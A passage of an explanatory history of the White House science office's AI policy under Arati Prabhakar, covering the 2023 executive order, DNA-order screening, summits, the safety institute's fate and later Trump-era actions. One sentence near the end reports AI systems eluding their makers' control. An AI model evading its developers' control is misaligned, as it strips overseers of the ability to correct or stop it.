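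| 5.1(g) | Publish a guide and data for foreign AI experts | Advises Homeland Security | 27 February 2024 |
| 5.2(g) | Report on AI and the power grid; build tools for energy and climate | Advises Energy | 27 April 2024 |
| 7.1(b) | Report on AI in criminal justice | Advises the attorney general | 29 October 2024 |
| 9(a)(iii) | Ask the public how to improve privacy assessments | Advises OMB | 27 April 2024 |
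| 10.1(a) | Convene a council on agencies' own use of AI | Vice chair, under OMB | 29 December 2023 |
| 10.1(b) | Issue rules for agencies' use of AI | Coordinates with OMB | 28 March 2024 |
| 10.1(d)(i) | Develop tools to help agencies follow those rules | Coordinates with NIST and OMB | 90 days after the rules |
| 10.2(a) | Decide where government most needs AI specialists, and how to hire them faster | **Leads jointly** with OMB | 14 December 2023 |
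| 10.2(b) | Convene a task force on hiring | Coordinates with Reed and OMB | 14 December 2023 |
| 11(a) | Build international support for managing AI risks | Coordinates with State | None |
| 12 | White House AI Council | Member | None |

OSTP had sole charge of one task and shared the lead on two. On the rest, it advised, coordinated, received reports or sat on a council. Section 5.2(h) separately required PCAST, which Prabhakar co-chaired, to publish a report by 27 April 2024 on how AI could help research on major problems, and PCAST delivered one.

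The White House AI Council coordinated how the government carried out the order. Reed chaired it, and the order named 28 other members, including the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Prabhakar told Levy that she enjoyed the council's meetings because, unlike at most senior meetings, the members had not settled everything beforehand.

### Screening orders for DNA and RNA

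Laboratories buy synthetic DNA and RNA from companies that make it to order. Section 4.4 of Executive Order 14110 addressed concerns that a customer could misuse this material and that AI could substantially increase the risk. It required Prabhakar to write a framework encouraging suppliers to screen purchases, after consulting eight named departments and officials. The framework had to cover which sequences could threaten national security, how suppliers should check their customers, and how they should report suspicious activity.

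OSTP published the framework on 29 April 2024, the first working day after the deadline, and revised it that September. Agencies that fund life-science research were to require their grant-holders to buy only from suppliers that followed it. Suppliers could show that they followed it by signing a statement. A supplier that ignored the framework broke no law but risked losing its federally funded customers. The requirement did not apply to buyers who used only private money.

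The funding condition was due to apply from 26 April 2025. Nine days later Trump signed an order on biological research safety in which he directed OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. He asked for much the same comprehensive and verifiable screening, but with stronger enforcement. OSTP, by then under Kratsios, missed the August deadline, which left suppliers and grant-holders unsure what would count as compliance.

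This was the only task that OSTP ran by itself, and the office finished it essentially on time. But the framework depended on funding conditions that other agencies had to impose, and those conditions were not due to start until after Prabhakar left.

### How much the agencies completed

Stanford Law School's *The politics of Biden's vast new AI order* reports that Daniel Ho, of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, noted when the order came out that the federal government had struggled to carry out earlier AI orders. Agencies did better with this one. Prabhakar told Levy in spring 2024 that they had met the 90-day milestones, and in October 2024 the White House announced that they had completed all of the more than one hundred actions due in the first year on schedule.

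That count came from the administration, but an outside check of one part supports it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in September 2024 that agencies had fully implemented all 13 management and staffing requirements it examined.

The State Department could complete some of the visa tasks without changing its rules, because the order asked it only to "consider" doing so. Other tasks had more visible results. For example, the National Science Foundation's pilot scheme to share computing power and data with researchers had supported more than 150 teams in 34 states.

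The recruitment drive had brought more than 250 AI specialists into government by October 2024, including over 30 in a new corps at the Department of Homeland Security. OSTP and OMB chose the priority areas, the personnel office gave agencies faster ways to hire, and the agencies recruited the specialists. The total is small for a government with more than two million civilian employees, but agencies had about a year and could not match technology companies' pay.

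### OMB's rules for agencies

OMB's rules probably changed the government's own conduct more than anything else in the order. OMB published a draft within days of the signing and the final memorandum, M-24-10, in March 2024. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer and apply minimum safeguards wherever its use of AI could affect people's rights or safety. In autumn 2024, OMB issued a second memorandum, M-24-18, on agencies' purchases of AI.

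Biden had instructed OMB to draw on the Blueprint and NIST's framework for those safeguards where appropriate. The suggested practices included checking for discrimination, telling people when an agency uses AI, and letting a person reconsider an adverse decision. Parts of the Blueprint thus became mandatory for federal agencies, with exceptions, but not for private companies. Prabhakar agreed with Levy that federal practice could help set a wider standard, and pointed out that the law already bans discrimination in hiring and lending.

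OMB replaced both memoranda in April 2025 with M-25-21 and M-25-22. The new rules keep chief AI officers and minimum safeguards, but merge the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact" AI, and put more weight on rapid adoption. After Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, OMB also began drafting guidelines against buying AI with "ideological biases or social agendas", according to Crowell & Moring's *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation*.

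### Was it a "tech panic"?

Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, an industry-friendly think tank, told Politico that the country was in a "tech panic cycle". Atkinson, who had worked with Reed in the 1990s, thought the White House should have been "the voice of reason and caution". Pirate Wires also argued, in a critical retrospective, that Biden's team always put safety first and was late with policies to secure the American lead.

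Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who had briefed Reed on generative AI that spring, told Politico the opposite. He argued that AI was advancing so quickly that the government had to get ahead of it, even without knowing exactly what it would do. Reed's more practical answer was that companies should take responsibility for the safety of their products.

Atkinson's complaint about panic fits the public rhetoric better than it fits the order's text. Reed told the Associated Press that Biden had more to worry about after watching a "Mission: Impossible" film at Camp David about a rogue AI. The order itself discouraged agencies from imposing general bans on generative AI, and it gave the research computing pilot the same 90-day deadline as the reporting duty.

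Some people feared that dramatic future dangers would draw attention away from present ones such as biased hiring software. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology had lobbied against this over the summer, and she said she was "thrilled" with the result. Reed told Politico that his job was "to lose sleep over both". Politico, quoted by Political Wire (2023), suspected that the White House had made the order so vast partly to hide the tension between the two camps. That may be so, but the order set real tasks with deadlines to address both camps' concerns. It was weakest on policing, where it asked the attorney general for a report on AI in criminal justice but set no new limits on the police.

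### Emergency powers

Some Republicans and free-market groups objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. They argued that Congress had passed it to secure supplies for national defence, and that he was stretching it to supervise a commercial industry in peacetime.

The administration could fairly reply that the demand was narrow. Biden used the act to collect information, not to license models or direct production, and the act's information-gathering power does not depend on a declared emergency. But the objection has some force, because the duty was open-ended and Congress had never debated it. A statute would have been a sounder basis and harder for the next president to remove.

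The order did use a true emergency power in another provision, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models. For that provision, Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015.

### Fellows and outside money

Shortly before the order, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker backed by Silicon Valley billionaires with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington (findings summarised in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). The fellows worked in congressional offices, think tanks, and the departments of Homeland Security, Defense and State. Critics called this a conflict of interest and feared that it would shift attention from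 rules that would restrain companies now to long-term risks. A 1970 law on staff exchanges permits such arrangements.

Lazzaro's summary does not place any fellow in OSTP or Reed's office, and it concerns Congress more than the order. But Politico later reported, in December 2023, that the RAND Corporation, a research institute with large grants from Open Philanthropy, had helped draft the order, including the reporting requirement.

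The funding should have been more transparent. But the critics' theory about its purpose does not fit the reporting duty well, because that duty fell most heavily on the largest developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The reporting duty also did not displace the provisions on present harms, which appear throughout the order's sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy.

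## Summits, public research and the last actions, November 2023 to January 2025

Vice President Harris flew to London the day after Biden signed the 2023 order, to represent the United States at the first international summit on AI safety. British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted it at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. OSTP played a small part in that summit and in the next one, in Seoul in May 2024. Harris, the Commerce Department and the State Department did most of the administration's AI diplomacy, while Prabhakar gave much of her attention in 2024 to AI research for public purposes and to the problem of sexual deepfakes.

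### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Sunak wanted the summit to focus on the most advanced models. In a speech at the US embassy on 1 November, Harris argued that AI safety should also cover harms that people were already suffering. Her examples included an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm and a young father who goes to prison because of biased face recognition (White House, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). A White House official told reporters that many people wanted governments to focus above all on catastrophic threats, and that Harris would press for action on both those threats and existing harms (Bilbassy-Charters, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*, 2023).

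OSTP's influence is easiest to see in that speech. Harris cited the Blueprint as an early step, and her examples resembled the harms Nelson's team had written about. The 2023 order also told OSTP to work with the State Department on international support for managing AI risks, so its staff may have helped prepare the trip. But *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters and Green, 2023) did not mention Prabhakar or her office.

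Harris made the main American announcements. She said the Commerce Department would have a US AI Safety Institute, 30 other countries had joined an American declaration on the military use of AI, and ten foundations had pledged $200 million for AI work in the public interest. The United States also signed the nonbinding Bletchley Declaration, along with the European Union and 27 other countries, including China. The declaration called for cooperation on AI safety and asked developers to submit their most advanced models for testing, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

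The Seoul summit was smaller and partly online. Harris spoke by video to the leaders' session on 21 May, and the United States joined nine other countries and the EU in the Seoul Declaration. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a longer statement, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The hosts had invited China only to the ministers' day, and it did not sign the ministers' statement.

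CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that the hosts had diluted the safety agenda by adding innovation and inclusivity, but thought the more important result was an agreement that national AI safety institutes would cooperate as a network. On the first day of the summit, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo published the US institute's strategy and announced plans for the network to meet in San Francisco, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*. The meeting took place that November.

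### The US AI Safety Institute and its successors

The 2023 executive order told NIST to develop tests and guidelines but did not mention an institute, though Prabhakar told Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, in *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2024) that it had instructed NIST to start one. Harris announced the AI Safety Institute two days after the order. OSTP never ran the institute, whose first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the National Economic Council.

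The institute's job was to find ways to measure the safety of advanced models, and to test them. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before release. Prabhakar, a former NIST director, told Hendrix that assessing models was "extremely challenging" and that the institute would need much more money. Its successor gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

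Kelly left in February 2025. That June the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre continued to test models, with more emphasis on national security and less on safety in general. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), named after Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

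The centre lost a new director within days of his appointment in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

Lutnick had meanwhile invited two White House officials, OSTP director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, dated the invitation to about April and said that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to the two men. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It did not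 name the office, but Reuters' account suggests it was Kratsios's or Cairncross's.

If that account is right, OSTP is now directly involved in testing AI models, which it never was under Prabhakar. A White House official told The Information that the move was necessary because of poor coordination with Commerce, and some people outside government think it could bring the centre more money and influence. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to suit the industry. That concern is hard to dismiss while the centre publishes nothing, because outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has altered its conclusions.

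### Europe and China

In 2024, Prabhakar told Hendrix that work on the 2023 order had helped to make the EU AI Act "somewhat more harmonized" with American policy.

The timing would have allowed Biden's executive order to influence the EU's AI Act. EU negotiators reached a deal on the act on 8 December 2023, less than six weeks after Biden signed the order. The final act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The order also used a training compute threshold, set ten times higher. Neither the European Commission's 2021 proposal nor the European Parliament's June 2023 text contained such a threshold.

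But the negotiators had been discussing stricter duties for the most capable models before the order came out. The act's definition of AI also follows one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, where Europeans and Americans were already working together. Most of the act, including its bans on some uses and its fines, has no counterpart in the order, so Prabhakar's claim is weak for the act as a whole. It is plausible for the rules on powerful models, though nobody has shown that the order caused the change.

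In January 2024 Prabhakar told the Financial Times that the U.S. and Chinese governments would work together on AI safety in the coming months, despite their dispute over chips. "Steps have been taken to engage in that process," she said. She thought they could agree on technical standards, and at Davos that month she said it would be "extremely constructive" to work out how to assess whether a model is safe and effective, according to Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024).

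The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* called the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

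The most significant result came in November 2024, when Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI, had suggested such a promise in comments to Axios in February, saying it would require little sacrifice and be a useful symbol. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) described the overall outcomes as modest.

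Prabhakar was right that the United States and China would talk, but the joint work on testing models she had hoped for did not follow. China did co-sponsor an American-led UN resolution on AI in March 2024. In May 2026, China's foreign ministry said that Xi and Trump had agreed to start a new dialogue between their governments, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

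### Prabhakar's view of risk

Prabhakar explained her view of risk most fully in June 2024, to Hendrix and in the Verge interview, *Biden’s top tech adviser says AI is a ‘today problem’*. She thought that a model's safety depends on how it is used. A language model might be good enough to suggest ideas for poems but dangerous as a source of medical advice, so nobody can call it safe in general. She compared the problem to drug trials, which are imperfect but show whether a medicine is safe and effective enough for particular patients. AI had no tests as good as these, and she told the Financial Times that the tools for assessing models were "very weak today".

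She also thought that people had too simple an idea of where new capabilities come from. Most of the discussion was about training models with more data and more computing power. She added two other sources:

- **New kinds of data.** A model trained on biological data, sensor readings or government records about people can do things that a chatbot can't, and brings different risks.
- **The system around the model.** People never use a model by itself. It might sit inside a chatbot, a self-driving car or a missile, and the consequences of a bad output differ accordingly.

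The 2023 order's lower threshold for biological data dealt with part of the first addition, but none of its thresholds depended on what a developer connected a model to. The same reporting duties applied to two models trained with the same computing power, even if one answered questions and the other ran machinery.

Prabhakar doubted that governments could keep the technology itself under control. She told The Verge that a model is a collection of weights and that "it's not like controlling nuclear materials". Even successful controls would restrict good uses as well as bad ones, because nearly every application has both. A tool for designing cancer drugs might also help someone design a biological weapon, and a program that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. She preferred to concentrate on harmful uses, many of which were already illegal, and said the difficulty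 was enforcing the law as AI multiplied the offences.

She is persuasive about models whose weights are already public, since anyone can copy them. The comparison with nuclear material works less well for training, because the largest models require thousands of specialised chips in big data centres, and officials can count chips and track who buys them. The administration acted on this through its export controls and the order's reporting duty.

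Enforcement against misuse also requires a person to prosecute. The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" after alarming reports of systems eluding their makers' control. Prabhakar anticipated this kind of danger in her point about models built into systems that act in the world, but existing criminal law, her preferred starting point, doesn't deal with it well.

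Prabhakar had little patience with companies that warned of human extinction from AI while racing to build it. She summed up their argument to The Verge as "It's the end of the world, and therefore we have to drive." She thought present harms deserved at least as much attention as the risk of extinction.

### AI for public missions

On 13 June 2024 OSTP held a conference in Washington called AI Aspirations to promote uses of AI that the market would not produce by itself. The speakers presented seven goals in fields such as health, weather forecasting and education. Evelyn Wang, who ran the Energy Department's agency for advanced research, described using AI to improve the electricity grid. Budget director Shalanda Young talked about making it easier for people to get disaster relief and student loans.

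The conference followed from Prabhakar's view that an AI model's capabilities depend on the data used to train it. Improving weather forecasts or developing new materials often requires models trained on technical data, and few companies have a commercial reason to build such models. She told The Verge that the most useful data for drug design come from clinical trials, but that pharmaceutical companies guard their results closely. She thought they would pool the data only if they could agree on how to pay one another.

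Hendrix raised an objection with Prabhakar from National Nurses United, a trade union. Its representative said that talk of AI curing cancer did not match what nurses saw in hospitals, where software was taking over their decisions. Prabhakar agreed that some employers were using AI to watch their staff in ways that "dehumanize jobs" and said workers must have a say in how employers introduce it. OSTP had asked the public about this kind of surveillance in May 2023.

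The clearest result was CATALYST, a Health and Human Services research programme that aims to use AI to predict whether a drug is safe and effective before human trials begin. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) linked it to the conference's goals. OSTP mainly set those goals and brought people together, because the agencies held the money for such research. Congress had just cut federal research spending, and Prabhakar complained to Hendrix that China had announced a 10% increase in the same week.

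### The campaign against image-based abuse

Prabhakar told Hendrix that officials had wondered in 2023 which of generative AI's many risks would first cause harm on a massive scale. By mid-2024 she thought the answer was fake sexual images of real people, mostly women and girls. Such abuse existed before AI, but image generators had made it trivially easy. She spoke of "some evidence" of an alarming rise but gave no figures.

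In May 2024 OSTP and the White House Gender Policy Council published a call to action for companies. They wanted a quick response while Congress considered legislation, and approached several industries because no single one could solve the problem. Payment companies, for example, could refuse to process sales of such images. Prabhakar said some already banned these payments in their terms of service but did not enforce the ban. Online platforms and device makers could make the images harder to create and spread.

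That September, the White House announced commitments from six organisations: Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose web archive many developers use for training. All six promised to source their data responsibly and guard it against sexual abuse material. The five companies also agreed to test their models for the problem and to remove nude images from training data where appropriate.

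The office had no power over companies, so getting these promises within four months was a real achievement. But the promises were as hard to enforce as the voluntary commitments of July 2023, and they did not cover the makers of specialised "nudify" apps, who had the least reason to cooperate.

Congress went further in the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Prabhakar had repeatedly asked Congress to legislate against AI's harms, but the bill's sponsors, and later Melania Trump, did more to get this act passed.

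### The last actions

The Biden administration's three largest AI actions after September 2024 came from other parts of government.

| Date | Action | Who led | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2024 | National security memorandum on AI | National security adviser Jake Sullivan, with Reed | Trump ordered a review of all Biden's security memoranda |
| 13 January 2025 | Export rule for AI chips and model weights | Commerce Department, with the National Security Council | Commerce announced that it would withdraw the rule on 13 May 2025 |
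| 14 January 2025 | Executive order on AI infrastructure | A task force under the National Economic Council, the National Security Council and Reed's office | Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025 |

The 2023 order had assigned the drafting of the memorandum to Sullivan and Reed. The memorandum directed the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster, within limits. A companion framework, for example, barred them from removing people from decisions about nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi made their statement on the subject three weeks later. The memorandum also gave the AI Safety Institute a formal charter as the centre of the government's testing of advanced models.

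The export rule let eighteen allies buy advanced chips almost freely, limited how many most other countries could buy, and continued to shut out countries under American arms embargoes, such as China. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful models, unless the developer had published them. Biden's government thus tried at the end of its term to control the core technology, which Prabhakar had called hard to do. Two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

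The infrastructure order required the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three federal sites where companies could build large data centres. The companies would pay for construction and supply enough clean power to match their use. Prabhakar had told Hendrix in June that she hoped growth in data centres would speed up the move to clean energy, though she thought forecasts of their electricity use were highly uncertain. Trump dropped the clean-power condition, but the Energy Department kept offering its land for data centres.

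On the evening Biden signed that order, Prabhakar held her last public event in office, at George Washington University. According to GW Today's *White House Adviser Arati Prabhakar Discusses AI, Climate Change and Promoting Health* (2025), she warned of a future with biased lending and constant surveillance. She also listed steps the administration had taken: banks must explain why an algorithm has turned down a loan, health care providers must check diagnostic AI for discrimination, and a Federal Trade Commission rule bans impersonating a business or agency to commit fraud. All three depended on regulators' legal powers, and the duty to explain a refusal of credit was much older than the administration.

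### Revocation and what followed

Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Three days later he signed a new order for officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one. In the same order, he asked Kratsios, AI adviser David Sacks and the national security adviser for a plan to keep the United States ahead in AI.

America's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, recommends more than 90 actions. It favours faster construction of data centres, exports of American AI to allies and fewer regulations. OSTP had a larger formal role in the plan than in the 2023 order, since Kratsios was one of the plan's lead authors and his office collected the public comments. The plan still keeps two pieces of Biden-era work. It recommends that the renamed safety institute test advanced models for security risks and that screening of synthetic DNA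 orders be strengthened.

In June 2026 Trump issued an order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Biden's order had given officials no such power. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, argued that the department's action amounted to licensing in practice.

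In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). As Biden did in 2023, Trump gave the job of coordinating AI policy to someone outside OSTP.

Historians will have to wait to learn more about who shaped Biden's policies. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can request his White House's records from 20 January 2030, and Biden could restrict some of them, including confidential advice from his aides, until 2037. But the Freedom of Information Act already covers OSTP's own agency records.
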